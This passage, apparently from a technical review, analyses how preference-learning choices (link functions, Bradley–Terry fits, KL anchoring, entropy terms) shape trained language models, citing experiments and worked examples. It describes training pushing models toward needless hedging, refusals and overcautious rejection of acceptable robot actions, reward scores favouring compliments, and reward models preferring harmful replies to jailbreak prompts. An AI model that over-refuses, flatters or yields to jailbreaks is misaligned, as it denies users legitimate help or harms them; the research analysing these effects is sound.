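| Identity (IPO) | 1.3 | 4 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Hinge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The hinge loss pushes the model toward the same target whether the majority is narrow or overwhelming. Suppose 55% of judges preferred the answer that supports immigration, and the starting model gave it 30% of the time. The logistic link would raise that to 34%, and the hinge loss would raise it to 63%. On a question where 99% of judges agree, the logistic link moves the model about ten times as far as IPO does. A model can therefore end up more extreme on consensus questions than on divided ones, and how much more depends largely on the link.

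Extrapolation also widens the differences between link functions. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the logistic link predicts that C beats A in 0.28% of comparisons, and the normal link predicts 0.05%. Training searches for high-scoring answers, which often lie beyond anything the judges compared, where the predicted score depends on the link and on how the network generalises. Picking the best of several answers uses only the order of their scores, so the link has little effect on that choice within the range of the data. KL-anchored training also uses the distances between scores, so the link affects it even within that range.

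When a developer adds scores for different qualities, the choice of link function can change which answer training favours. For example, a developer might score answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, each time against the same baseline answer, and add the two scores. Answer X beats the baseline 99% of the time on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness, while answer Y wins 80% and 85%. The logistic scores add up to 4.8 for X and 3.1 for Y, so training favours X. The identity link adds the win rates themselves, which gives 1.54 for X and 1.65 for Y, so training favours Y, the safer answer.

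## What does a Bradley–Terry fit learn when people do not choose as it assumes?

With any of the usual link functions, the reward model gives each answer one score and predicts choices from the difference between two scores. Judges disagree, apply different criteria and sometimes have no preference, so their choices may not follow from any single set of scores. Training still produces such a set, and the language model picks up dispositions from it.

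### When choices fit the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons instead of assuming that hidden scores exist. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the choices exactly if, and only if, each answer has a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{P(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

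The number $h$ is the exponential of the score, so the condition requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons, as they do under the logistic link.

Some ways of producing data guarantee this. Suppose a developer draws every winning answer from one distribution, $p_+$, and every losing answer from another, $p_-$, and neither draw depends on the other. The choices then always fit, and the score is

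$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

The Olmo 3 pairs that Blank and colleagues studied come close to this recipe, since a large model wrote each winner and a small model wrote each loser. An answer's score therefore measures how much more likely the large model is to write it than the small model is. Suppose the large model opens with a compliment four times as often, and the two models' answers with a compliment are otherwise alike. The compliment then adds log 4, or about 1.4 points, to the score, even though no reader has said they like compliments. So even a perfect fit is no evidence that the scores reflect anyone's values.

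When a developer produces the winning answer by correcting the losing one, the winner depends on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

### The nearest model depends on the pairs

If no scores satisfy the condition, training still has a well-defined target. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\}) \sim \tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

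Here $\omega$ is the real probability that judges prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the KL term measures how far the model's prediction is from it. $\tilde P$ reflects how often each pair appears in the data, and $C$ and $Z$ are constants that do not depend on the scores. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choices, giving the most weight to the pairs that judges compared most often.

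The team checked this on synthetic data. They took choice probabilities that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that they no longer fitted, without changing which Bradley–Terry model was nearest. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to that model's scores in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original data and 0.07 for the altered. But the predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data, compared with 2.8 for the original.

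The Bradley–Terry model nearest to people's choices can depend on which pairs they compare. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine, and judges compare a direct answer, a hedged answer and a refusal. Sixty percent of judges like the direct answer best and the refusal least. The other 40% like the hedged answer best and the direct answer least. Each judge always chooses the reply they prefer, so the direct answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the hedged answer always beats the refusal.

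No set of scores reproduces these win rates. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the fit puts the hedged answer 0.31 points above the direct one and predicts that it wins 58% of their contests, but it wins only 40%. If judges compare only the direct and hedged answers, the fit puts the direct answer 0.41 points ahead. If the remaining comparisons split evenly between the two pairs that include a refusal, the direct answer leads once direct-against-hedged comparisons make up more than half the data.

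With $\beta = 1$, training on all three pairs multiplies the odds of hedging over answering directly by 1.36, while training on the single pair multiplies the odds of answering directly by 1.5. An evaluator would find that one model had learned caution and the other bluntness, even though the same people supplied both sets of comparisons.

Developers seldom choose these proportions, because the pairs usually come from whatever a model generated. A model that refuses often will supply more pairs with refusals, and in this example that can be enough to turn a direct model into a hedging one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out more generally, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, that a Bradley–Terry reward depends on the model that generated the answers, because each score implicitly compares an answer with the others in the data. A sufficiently flexible model that estimates each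 pair's win rate separately avoids this dependence. The hedging therefore depends on both the texts and the choice model, and changing either could remove it.

### Hidden groups and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions they followed. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the alternatives.

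The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. The next table adds utilities to the medical example, on a scale that both groups share. The scores come from a fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs, with the direct answer's score set to zero.

| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
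|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% | 0 |
| Hedged | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% | −1.24 |

The direct answer has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each alternative. The hedged answer still gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because it beats the refusal every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. The direct answer is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that preference training inherits the Borda count's known tendency to rank another option above the Condorcet winner.

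Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the 60% had pretended to prefer refusals to hedged answers, the hedged answer's average win rate would have fallen to 40%, and the direct answer would have come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, so this limitation is not unique to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the hedged answer were worth 30 to the minority instead of 3. Every judge would make the same choices, but the hedged answer's average utility would rise to 13.2, more than twice the direct answer's. However, the Bradley–Terry ranking does match average utility if hidden context adds independent noise to every answer's utility, drawn from the same, reasonably regular distribution.

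The Borda count uses only how each person ranks the answers, which causes problems when some people care much more than others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-advice chatbot has customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which badly hurts the few who need it. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard when the most extreme preferences are dangerous.

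Researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to test how hidden context affects a reward model. Judges had labelled half of this data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion applied. The researchers had reward models score pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful output from a model. The harmful reply scored higher in 52.4% of cases after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness data and 25.1% after training on both.

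They then replaced the single score with a distribution of scores and trained on the same combined data. When they ranked replies by average score, the harmful reply won more often than before, in 30.5% of cases with one version and 32.1% with another. The rate fell to 20.3% and 13.4% only when they ranked replies by a pessimistic score, the first percentile of each distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than with the standard model. Changing the choice model was therefore not enough to produce the improvement. These figures describe reward models, and the team did not train a chatbot with those models.

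### An experiment in which only the loss changes

The Borda theorem determines only the order of the scores, but KL-anchored training also uses their sizes. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading the sizes can be in a setting where they knew the truth.

In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube toward a goal, past an object it should not touch. A language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, takes a description of the layout and the push as input and assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes. The real outcome also depends on friction, control delay and a small error in the stated distance, none of which appear in the description. The team simulated all 80 combinations of these factors for each case, which gave them the exact frequency of every outcome. They first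 trained the model on such frequencies. On new layouts, its estimated probability of a hazard (the cube falling or something hitting the protected object) was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

They then continued training with comparisons. A truthful judge sees what happened in one simulated push and picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss treats the model's own probabilities as the strengths of the two candidates:

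$$\ell_{\mathrm{BT}} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{p_l}{p_w}\Big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the winner and the loser. The alternative loss, called Full Channel, uses the judge's rule. It adds up the model's probabilities for all the outcomes that would have led the judge to give the recorded verdict, and training raises that total. Both losses received identical comparisons.

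A smaller case shows why the results differ. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right the other half, never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because the middle is closer to the right than the left is. All three pairs split evenly, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each outcome has a probability of one third, including the one that never happens. Full Channel takes into account that "left" can beat "middle" only when the cube goes left, so it infers probabilities of 50% for left, 50% for right and 0% for middle.

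The robot experiment produced the same kind of error. Before the comparisons, the model gave 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that none of the 80 simulations produced. After Bradley–Terry training with 64 comparisons per case, that share rose to 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another. Across all amounts of data, it ranged from 33% to 43%. With Full Channel and the two other controls, it never exceeded 1.4%.

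One of these controls trained directly on the outcomes. The other, which the paper calls the self control, tested whether further training alone would disturb the model. The team drew the "real" outcomes from the starting model's own predictions and trained with Full Channel on the judge's verdicts. The best possible model for this data is the starting model, so any change is drift caused by training. With 64 comparisons per case, the probability the model gave to outcomes that never occur rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 points.

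The team also computed the expected result before training, which was possible because the optimum of the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the true frequencies, how candidates are chosen and the judge's rule. They recorded a cryptographic hash of the prediction to prove that they had not adjusted it later. The prediction put 37.9 points of probability on outcomes that never occur. They measured distance by total variation, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. With 1,024 comparisons per case, the trained model was 8 to 9 points from the predicted optimum, while the true frequencies and the starting model were 34 to 45 points away.

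A cruder forecast mixed the starting model with a uniform distribution until it misplaced the same total probability as the optimum. This forecast was 5 to 9 points less accurate, so the computed optimum also predicted which outcomes would gain probability. Extra comparisons brought the model closer to the distorted optimum, so collecting more data would not have corrected the error. A single training step was too noisy to forecast this way.

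An ordinary accuracy check would have missed most of this, because the model still picked the most frequent outcome in about 94% of cases, down from 95%. But some of the misplaced probability fell on hazards, so the model appeared more cautious. Under the safety threshold chosen for the original model, it rejected acceptable pushes in about 13% of cases, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold eliminated the extra wasted pushes, but doing so required the true frequencies that comparisons were supposed to replace.

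Part of the effect came from four physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that has fallen off the table but lies on it. When the team removed these and retrained, 27 to 30 points of probability remained on outcomes that never occurred, but the average loss in decision quality fell below one point. Using a finer set of 252 simulations per case reduced the misplaced probability to between 34 and 37 points. The result held under five ways of choosing candidates. In the main set-up, which drew candidates mostly from the model's predictions, the order of the optimum's probabilities differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 cases, so the Borda theorem should not be applied to data where some pairs are compared more often than others.

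The experiment covers one task, one small model and one judge. Its loss matches DPO with $\beta = 1$ and a constant reference model that treats all outcomes as equally likely, instead of the usual reference model. In the left–middle–right case, an accurate reference would leave the model unchanged, because every pair splits evenly. The 33 to 43 points are therefore not an estimate of what DPO does to a chatbot. Full Channel can't readily be applied to chatbots either, since nobody can write down the rule by which people judge essays or medical advice.

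### Replacing the choice model

Several groups have tried alternatives to Bradley–Terry that change more than the link function. The experiments useful to an evaluator keep the comparisons fixed and examine how the trained model behaves.

| Alternative | What changes | Same comparisons? | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Judges compare the quality of decisions instead of total reward | Yes for human data, no for synthetic data | Fit to choices, task performance |
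| Ties | Judges can have no preference | Yes, with ties labelled by language models | Performance after fine-tuning |
| Ordinal rewards | Each answer gets a distribution over ratings | Yes, in one ablation | Accuracy, calibration |
| Nash learning | Each pair gets its own win probability, and the training goal changes | Same summarisation task, but two changes at once | Win rates |
| Cyclic preferences | Each answer gets several numbers | Yes for the reward models, no for later training on fresh answers | Accuracy, win rates, answer length |

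*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests its regret model on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The usual model adds up the rewards along each route. The regret model also uses where the van started and ended, so it can rank a route that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash above one that ends with the van about to crash. It predicted the human choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. Rewards learned with the regret model from small samples of these choices also led to near-optimal driving more often, though both models did well with large samples.

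The selection of pairs mattered here too. The usual model performed worse than random driving without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to help it. For language models, however, replacing the usual model often changes nothing. The paper shows that the two models are equivalent when both options start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance events, as with two complete answers to one prompt. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either model.

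**Ties.** Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + \theta\, e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The parameter $\theta$ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. Most datasets force judges to choose. If judges settle ties at random, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit underestimates every gap between scores. With $\theta = 3$, two equally good answers tie half the time, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77, and a true gap of 4 becomes 3.5. Weak preferences shrink proportionally more than strong ones, so the trained model expresses them more faintly than the judges' true scores warrant. In the experiments, language models added the tie labels, and fine-tuning with the model that includes $\theta$ outperformed ordinary Bradley–Terry on that data. The experiments did not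 test whether people tie in the same pattern.

**Ordinal rewards.** *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model assign probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9 for each answer. The probability that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. With continuous ratings and Gumbel noise, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing this method with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1%. A further variant improved calibration, but it also used labels rating answers as good, normal or bad, so the gain cannot be attributed to the choice model alone.

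The rating distribution could record a split panel, with half its weight on 1 and half on 9. But the method averages the ratings into one reward, so a divisive answer gets the same reward as one that everybody rates 5. Averaging also keeps rewards between 1 and 9, whereas Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. This limit could restrain how far the language model moves on near-unanimous questions, but the paper's experiments concern the reward model's judgements, so they do not show whether it does.

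A panel can have cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if no individual does. Scores cannot represent a cycle. In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the winner of each pair directly. They then look for a language model that is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival's answers beat its answers more than half the time.

The paper illustrates the difference with three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while maximising a Bradley–Terry reward selects one answer every time. But this comparison leaves out the KL anchor. The largest gap between the fitted scores is about 0.07, so training with the anchor at $\beta = 1$ would change the odds between any two answers by at most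 about 7%. The collapse onto one answer comes from unrestrained maximisation as much as from the choice model. The paper's experiments compare summaries by win rate, as judged by another language model, and don't show which dispositions changed.

**Cyclic preferences.** Comparing every pair directly becomes expensive as the number of answers grows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each answer a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, answer $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and its log-odds of beating answer $j$ are

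$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Setting every $b$ to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Three answers placed evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops this approach by separating the cyclic part of preferences from the part that a ranking can express.

Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from ratings of honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities. Their model predicted 100% of the choices in these cycles, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. No ranking can get more than two of the three choices in a cycle right. They then trained both kinds of reward model on the same set of about 80,000 ordinary comparisons. On a standard benchmark, their model's average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry, when both used a small base model, and 91.9% compared with 90.6% when both used a larger one.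 These gains do not show that human preferences contain many cycles, since the extra numbers their model assigns to each answer could help in other ways.

The main results for these five alternatives concern prediction, win rates or task performance. Zhang and colleagues also report incidental evidence of a trained language model's disposition, in a column listing average answer length. They trained Llama-3-8B against both kinds of reward model, using two sizes of reward model and two training algorithms. After the third round, the language models trained with the cyclic version wrote longer answers in all four comparisons, by between 17% and 65%. Their win rates were also higher in all four, but lower once the benchmark corrected for length.

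This suggests that changing the choice model can change how much a language model writes, and that the change can look like an improvement when measured by win rate. It doesn't show that cycles were responsible. The two reward models may produce scores on different scales, which would alter the effective strength of the KL anchor at the same $\beta$. Each language model also generated its own answers in later rounds, so small early differences could have grown.

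## What does the KL anchor leave in the trained model?

For two answers A and B, the exact solution of the KL-anchored objective multiplies the reference model's odds by an exponential of the score gap. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

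The left side is the trained model's log-odds of giving A instead of B. It is the sum of the reference model's log-odds, which are inherited unchanged, and the score gap divided by $\beta$, which is learned in training.

### A panel that splits 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a score gap of $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The table shows how often the trained model then gives A, for three reference models and four values of $\beta$.

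| Reference model gives A | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 23.6% | 36.8% | 88.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% of the time | 55.3% | 70.0% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| 80% of the time | 83.2% | 90.3% | 99.2% | 99.995% |

With $\beta = 1$ and a neutral reference model, the trained model reproduces the judges' split between A and B. If the reference model already gives A 80% of the time, its bias adds to the judges' preference, and the trained model gives A 90.3% of the time. If the reference model gives A only 20% of the time, the trained model gives A 36.8% of the time, even though most judges prefer A. An evaluator who saw only this second trained model might conclude that the judges preferred B.

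Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the learned term and doesn't change the inherited one. If A starts at 20%, it overtakes B once $\beta$ falls below 0.61, and a $\beta$ of 0.38 would bring it to 70%. If A starts at 80%, no value of $\beta$ gives 70%, because A has the higher score and training can only raise its probability. With a neutral reference model, $\beta = 0.25$ turns a 70% majority into 96.7%, and the extra 26.7 points are an artifact of the objective.

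Evaluators usually measure stances, and each stance covers a great many possible answers. The formula extends to groups of answers. If $S$ is the set of supportive answers to a question and $O$ the set of opposing ones,

$$\frac{\pi^*(S \mid x)}{\pi^*(O \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(O \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid S\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid O\big]}$$

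where each average runs over the reference model's answers with that stance. At small $\beta$ the best-scoring answers dominate these averages, so a stance can gain ground even if its typical answer scores no better. Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same mean, and supportive answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 against 0.3 for opposing ones. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of support by 1.08. With $\beta = 0.25$, it multiplies them by 3.6. The judges had no preference between the stances on average, and the supportive answers were merely more uneven.

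In real models, the learned term can also contain inherited leanings, because reward models keep some from their base models. The additive form is still useful in practice, for example for imitating a different $\beta$ when the trained model generates text.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL anchor biases the outcome even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly. They showed that the trained model still departs from those preferences unless $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is neutral. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer almost no chance, and training then leaves that answer almost no chance too, for any fixed score gap. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed the reward model, either for squeezing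 diverse preferences into one score or for overfitting.

To see how often the extreme case arises, they generated two answers per prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probability for one answer over the other was usually close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's was spread much more evenly across that range. They suspect that answer length causes this. A language model's probability for an answer is a product over its tokens, so twenty extra tokens with an average probability of one half make an answer about a million times less likely, regardless of its content. A large gap in probability between two answers is therefore weak evidence that the model gives much more probability to one view than to the other.

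Replacing the KL divergence with another member of its family, the f-divergences, does not remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues show that with any f-divergence, the reference model's probability still multiplies a function of the score. The others are also worse in one respect, because only KL reproduces the reward model's preferences when the reference model is neutral and $\beta = 1$.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

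$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The solution makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. It no longer depends on the reference model, so in the example above the trained model gives A and B in the ratio 70 to 30 whatever its starting point.

Applying the entropy bonus directly ruined OPT-1.3B. The trained model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. There are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and the reward model gives each of them some score, so together they took most of the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the reference model to filter what counts as language. They applied the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability exceeded a threshold, and kept a KL-style penalty elsewhere.

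They then measured how far each trained model's split between two answers was from the reward model's. With the remedy in place of the KL penalty, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). The Llama result is for $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best setting reduced the divergence less, from 1.53 to 1.33.

The remedy also had unintended effects. In the Llama run with the 29% improvement, average answer length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. Average lengths in both models level off at 256 or 257 tokens, as they would if answers were hitting a length limit. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method adds an entropy bonus. Only the penalty differed between the runs, so the longer answers are an artifact of the objective. An evaluator who did not know about the change might have attributed them to judges who like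 detail.

### One setting with two jobs

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, far below the value at which a neutral model would match its judges. At $\beta = 0.1$, training turns an 80% majority among the judges into a 99.9999% preference in such a model.

They blame the KL penalty, which can be misleading, since raising $\beta$ makes the answers less one-sided. Their point is that the penalty does two jobs with one setting. It can be written as

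$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,H(\pi)$$

where the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is large when the model writes things the reference model finds unlikely, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that the reward counts for more also lowers the incentive to vary. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, and the log-odds at the optimum become

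$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers the usual objective. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training on the 70–30 panel produces a model that gives A 72.8% of the time if the reference model gives it 80% of the time, and 67.0% if the reference model gives it 20% of the time. Both results are close to the panel's 70%. However, the reference model then has little influence on anything else, including the fluency of the text, and Slocum and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1.

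Researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF comparisons with DPO and with their own method, which gives entropy a separate weight. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept using the same name, gender and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities one token at a time, made the stories more varied but also produced strings that were not words. The separate entropy weight gave a similar gain in variety with much less damage to the text.

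Whether a trained model should match the panel at all depends partly on why the raters disagree. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the proportions matter and a model that always names the majority's choice would mislead. But raters of the HH-RLHF data disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues point out that much of this may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority removes noise, as taking a vote would. We cannot tell from the votes alone whether the minority disagreed or made mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

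### Where the variety goes

The same decomposition is central to a dispute about why trained models repeat themselves, a tendency researchers call mode collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one, although the models could state the correct distribution. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

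A model that always gives the majority's answer has also lost variety, so this loss of variety counts as a disposition in the sense used here. Some researchers attribute it to the objective, and others to the preference data.

### An optimum that is already narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask what model fully successful training would produce. They want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, and they use the log-odds formula to show that common settings rule this out.

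If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their odds after training are $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.001$, a common value in reinforcement learning, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times more likely. If two answers get the same reward, their odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Correct answers to a maths problem usually all get a reward of 1, so training leaves an unusual correct solution as rare relative to the common one as it was before.

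When both reward and starting probability differ, exactly one value of $\beta$ gives two answers equal chances:

$$\beta = \frac{R(y_2)-R(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In the paper's simulation, the answer that the reference model favoured had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer answer had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the trained model should switch to favouring the rarer answer at $\beta = 0.132$, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. The paper also tests the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's and has a reputation for preserving variety. It leads to a different family of optimal models, but these can be just as narrow.

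In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was asked for a random number that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

This result only partly fits their theory. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that stops giving one of the numbers has gone past the optimum, unless the base model hardly ever gave that number. The theory explains why nothing in the objective restores the balance, but something during training must have destroyed it.

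The remedy cancels the inherited term. For every answer above a quality threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues replace the reward with

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Putting this into the exact solution gives all good answers the same probability. Many of the runs with this reward produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

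The evidence is weaker on open-ended chat. Qwen3-1.7B was trained against a reward model and then tested on how many functionally different answers it gave to creative prompts. The count was 4.01 for the base model, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the altered reward. Each count had a standard error of about 0.25, so the standard methods caused no clear loss by this measure. A second measure, based on differences in meaning, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 after standard training, and the altered reward did not restore it.

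Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the same formula but judges the optimum differently. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, lowering $\beta$ moves the optimum toward the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure because rare correct answers stay rare. Dymetman considers it ideal because it is the closest to the base model among all models that are never wrong.

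Dymetman argues that collapse happens because a real network can usually only approximate this ideal. At small $\beta$, the objective rewards removing the last few wrong answers far more than keeping the right ones in proportion. In a five-answer example, one candidate is right 93% of the time and has nearly the ideal proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. The example's probabilities imply that the KL-anchored objective scores the second candidate higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

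### Popular answers become more popular

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the other part of the objective. Expected return is the average reward over the model's own answers, so each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the model already gives it. They analyse a model that picks one of a fixed set of answers and follows the exact gradient. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average,

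$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two equally good answers have the same advantage. While that advantage is positive, the more probable answer gains probability faster, and its lead then makes it gain faster still.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers 50%, and both correct answers earn the same reward. The KL-anchored optimum keeps the correct answers in their original ratio of 60 to 40. If the model follows the equation above, without an anchor, the ratio reaches roughly 83 to 17 by the time wrong answers are down to 1%.

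Sinha and colleagues write that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a penalty adds a term to the gradient, and in their idealised setting that term pulls the model back toward the KL-anchored optimum. Collapse is therefore inevitable only when the anchor is absent. With a very weak anchor, training may stop long before the pull has much effect. The equation also gives no movement if every available answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero.

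Their correction divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. At equilibrium, an answer's probability is proportional to its reward. They added the correction to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. They measured the share of valid answers that the trained models found on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known set of valid answers.

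| HypoSpace task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
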